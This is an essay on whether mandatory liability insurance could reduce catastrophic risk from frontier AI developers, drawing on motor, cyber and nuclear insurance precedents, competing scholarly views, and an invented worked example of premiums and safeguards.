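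*The Accident Externality from Driving* (Edlin and Karaca-Mandic, 2006) estimated the accident costs that drivers impose on one another and found them large in states with dense traffic and small in states with little. A tax on driving could charge drivers for these costs, but no insurer has a reason to charge its customers for accidents that other insurers will pay for.

AI developers could impose similar costs on each other. If one company's release pushes its rivals to cut their safety testing short, the rivals' expected losses go up, but the first company's premium stays the same.

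### Insurers and safer cars

Insurers can also reduce harm by making the product safer. Three associations, whose members had about 80 percent of the American motor insurance market, founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. It crash-tests cars, publishes ratings and studies details such as headlight design. Trout sees it as a solution to a coordination problem, since millions of drivers could never have organised and paid for this research themselves. Individual carmakers would also have had trouble stopping competitors from benefiting from their safety improvements.

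Weil's example was its ratings of how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Car buyers might not demand that kind of safety, but insurers have to pay the claims that result when cars lack it.

The example supports compulsory insurance less than it appears to. When the institute began, only Massachusetts, New York and North Carolina required drivers to insure, so insurers evidently had enough reason to fund it without a general mandate. The institute also rates cars, whose makers don't buy the drivers' policies, so a carmaker can't punish insurers for a bad rating by taking its business elsewhere. An AI developer could, because it would be both the maker of the product and the insurer's customer.

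It is also hard to say how much safer the institute has made the roads. American deaths per mile fell by 90 percent over the twentieth century, and Trout says only that insurers contributed to the decline. Vehicle design clearly accounts for a good part of it. The federal road safety agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 600,000 lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts. Better roads, better emergency medicine and less drunk driving also helped.

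These figures reflect both regulation and insurance. Federal rules required carmakers to fit seat belts and later airbags, but insurers had lobbied for the airbag rule. Insurers might therefore do a lot for AI safety by arguing for good regulation, even if their premiums change nobody's behaviour.

### The warning from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurance, which companies buy against hacking and data breaches, is a better guide to AI than motor insurance. They say cyber insurance has mostly failed to make its customers more secure after more than two decades.

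The first problem was a lack of data. American states made companies report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, and companies kept quiet about the rest to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Most early cyber policies covered only data breaches because insurers knew something about them. When insurers later covered more kinds of attack, the attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

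Insurers also found it hard to tell which customers were careful. They usually relied on long questionnaires, but a company can truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it has set the system up badly. Better inspections might have driven annoyed customers to a competitor. Most insurers therefore based premiums largely on a company's revenue or industry, so a firm that spends $200,000 on better security can pay the same premium as a similar firm that spends nothing.

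Insurers also did not know which safeguards worked best. They could have learned from their own claims, but the lawyers they hired after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording or sharing what had gone wrong, in case a court later saw it. This could reduce the insurer's payout but make the next attack more likely.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, some of them worse. A victim may never learn that an attacker used an AI tool, and few insurers employ people who can examine a frontier model. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and common enough to study. For most other AI risks, they prefer laws that require companies to report incidents and explain their safeguards.

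Their case is strong for a rule that makes thousands of businesses insure their AI agents, but weaker for one that covers a handful of frontier developers. An insurer can't send engineers to every small firm that buys a $20,000 policy, but it can afford to inspect a developer that pays $40 million. The shortage of data would be worse, though, because a few developers produce far less evidence than thousands of hacked companies.

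Trout replied to them in January 2026. He says that cyber insurers have recently improved, and that they now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic safeguards to require. They are also profitable, so their prices must be roughly right on average. But an insurer can profit from customers who are no safer than before, so insurers' profits show only that they learned to charge enough.

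He argues more convincingly that even a crude premium can discourage risky activity. An insurer can charge a developer more for deploying more, even if it can't tell how careful the developer is. That could slow deployment without making any particular model safer.

### When Trout expects insurance to help

In his December 2025 paper, Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only when something has already pushed a developer's care below the ideal level, and when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. If the developer already took the ideal amount of care, insurance could only make it less careful.

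The familiar reason a company takes too little care is that it couldn't pay for the harm it might do. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas drilling in Texas, where an insurance requirement improved small producers' environmental record. The study is probably better evidence for an AI insurance mandate than anything from motor insurance, because it concerns companies that could escape their debts through bankruptcy.

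Trout was surprised to conclude that this isn't the main problem with frontier AI. He asked which developers could pay a $20 billion claim, which is about the most he thinks insurers would cover for one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but his figures date from mid-2025, and Anthropic, at least, has grown enormously since. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash.

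The $20 billion figure reflects insurers more than it reflects AI. In the earlier example of a $200 billion disaster, most developers would still be unable to pay in full. In effect, Trout argues that insurance can't do much about this shortfall for the largest companies.

He worries more about competition. Developers already have good commercial reasons to fix common faults such as false statements, because customers notice them. But preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers and may let a rival release first. He cites reports of developers rushing tests for dangerous abilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. This evidence doesn't measure how much care developers take, but all of it suggests they take too little.

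A fair premium would not solve this. If a developer can afford to pay for a disaster itself and expects to lose $100 million a year to claims, buying insurance at that price would barely change its choices, as Trout acknowledges. Insurers would also have to impose safety rules, pay for research, or take similar steps. They can do so more freely than developers because they don't care which of their customers wins the AI race.

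Research is the clearest example of harm reduction that a shared insurer would fund but a single developer would not. Suppose a $100 million project would prevent $40 million of expected losses at each of five developers. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would, because it would avoid $200 million of expected losses. If each developer had a different insurer, no insurer would pay for the project, which is another reason for the single insurer that Trout proposes.

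The developers also share a reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident, the public and regulators turned against the whole nuclear industry, including the companies that had run their plants well. Each AI developer would benefit from its rivals' caution but might prefer to let them pay for it. Even well-intentioned developers can misjudge a model's safety. If five of them each have an independent 10 percent chance of judging a dangerous model safe, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will release it.

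Nuclear power is an awkward precedent here, as Trout recognises, because its operators already had liability insurance from an industry pool when the Three Mile Island accident happened. They set up their inspection body and the mutual linked to it only afterwards. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better than ordinary insurers, but fear of another accident may have improved safety as much as the mutual did.

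Developers may also neglect catastrophes because they are overconfident. Start-ups attract optimists, and the company most willing to race ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers also have little data on AI disasters, but regulators make them plan for rare losses. European rules, for instance, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. Insurers should therefore give the risk at least some attention.

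Trout is less certain about bailouts. A developer that the government considers vital might expect public money after a disaster and take more risks as a result. But a disaster could also lead the government to punish the industry, and developers who expected that would have a reason to be careful.

Even where these problems exist, insurers may do little about them. Trout expects insurers to try hardest when they have a few large customers and so much money at stake that they can't afford to wait for claims. He also wants liability to be strict and clear, so that preventing harm pays better than hiring lawyers. Insurers that cover company directors often make little effort to prevent misconduct, and those that cover employers against discrimination claims tend to teach their customers how to avoid lawsuits.

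Trout agrees with his critics that ordinary insurance sold in the ordinary way would probably do little about AI catastrophes. He thinks lawmakers could design something better, while Schwarcz and Wolff would focus on reporting rules. Both sides support making developers disclose more.

### Two precautions and one premium

Suppose a developer's models cause 400 small claims a year, averaging $250,000 each, for a total of $100 million. There is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone uses one of the models to cause an epidemic or attack that does $100 billion of damage, for which the developer would be liable. That adds $100 million of expected harm a year. The developer's insurance policy has a $1 billion limit.

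The developer could adopt either of two precautions, each costing $20 million a year. Closer monitoring of its agents would prevent 30 percent of the small claims and a tenth of the catastrophes. A safeguard against helping people make pathogens would halve the chance of a catastrophe but prevent no small claims. (All the figures are invented.)

| Yearly effect, $ million | Agent monitoring | Pathogen safeguard |
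|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented in small claims | 30 | 0 |
| Harm prevented in catastrophes | 10 | 50 |
| Insurer's saving with a $1 billion limit | About 30 | About 0.5 |
| Insurer's saving with a limit above $100 billion | 40 | 50 |

The pathogen safeguard does more good, but with a $1 billion limit it would save the insurer only about $0.5 million a year. The developer would not spend $20 million to get that saving, even if the insurer passed on all of it. The monitoring, however, would pay for itself in lower premiums.

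The insurer could also check that the monitoring works. Chance alone would normally change the number of small claims by no more than about 40 from year to year, so a drop from 400 to 280 would be obvious. But if the pathogen safeguard worked exactly as described, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from 99.0 to 99.5 percent, so ten such years would provide almost no evidence that it worked.

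A higher limit would help only if the insurer did not underestimate the risk. An insurer that assumed a tenth of the true risk would value the safeguard at $5 million a year.

According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the developer might not even get a discount for monitoring, because an insurer that based its premium on revenue would charge the same either way. The developer might then keep monitoring only if customers wanted it. Trout would have the insurer require the pathogen safeguard as a condition of cover. But a competing insurer could drop the condition, expect to pay only $0.5 million more in claims, and save the developer $20 million. A single insurer would not face that competition, but if the developers owned it, they might vote against the expense.

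Weil is right that some precautions, such as monitoring, protect against both everyday harms and catastrophes. But premiums that rewarded only precautions against everyday harms could increase the risk of catastrophe. A developer with a limited number of safety engineers might move them from pathogen safeguards to work on refunds and data leaks, because that work would earn discounts. It would be safer for a regulator to require the most important catastrophe precautions directly.

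### What to measure after a mandate begins

An evaluator would have to judge the insurance before knowing whether catastrophes had become rarer. The four measures in the table would give some early evidence of whether the insurance was working, though each could mislead.

| Measure | Encouraging result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Premium differences | Safer developers pay less for the same cover and amount of use | The cheaper developer may just be better at paperwork |
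| Conditions imposed | Developers adopt safeguards they did not already have | Insurers may list things that every developer does anyway |
| Claims paid | Victims recover most of their losses quickly | Fewer payments may mean better lawyers instead of less harm |
| Refusals | Insurers turn away developers that fail independent safety tests | Insurers may be avoiding AI altogether |

Premiums would be hard to compare across developers because developers differ. Officials would do better to have each insurer quote the same developer two prices, one with a particular safeguard and one without. If a $20 million safeguard earned a $0.5 million discount, officials would know that the discount alone was too small to justify adopting it.

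The evaluator should also record who checks each condition and what happens when a developer breaks it. A rule that every model must pass an outside test has little effect if the insurer renews the policy after a failure. The evaluator should record refusals to insure developers separately from refusals to pay victims' claims, because a high rate of rejected claims might mean that the policies covered much less than lawmakers intended.

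The evaluator should compare claims with incident reports that include harm that never led to a claim. The evaluator should also count incidents relative to how much people use the models, because fast growth in use could otherwise make a successful law look like a failure. If incidents per use were already falling before the mandate, the evaluator should not attribute to the law a decline that would have happened anyway.

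To detect moral hazard, officials would need to know how much developers spent on safety, and how many people worked on it, before they were insured. Officials should start collecting those figures at least a year before the requirement takes effect. If a developer cut its safety spending once it was insured, and the insurer did nothing to make up for the cut, the mandate would probably be making things worse.

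Cohen and Dehejia could compare states that changed their laws in different years. Frontier developers mostly release the same model everywhere at once, so there may be no similar comparison for AI. Lawmakers could create a rough comparison by phasing the requirement in, perhaps drawing lots to decide which developers start a year early. With so few companies, the results would still be uncertain, and those chosen to start early would object.
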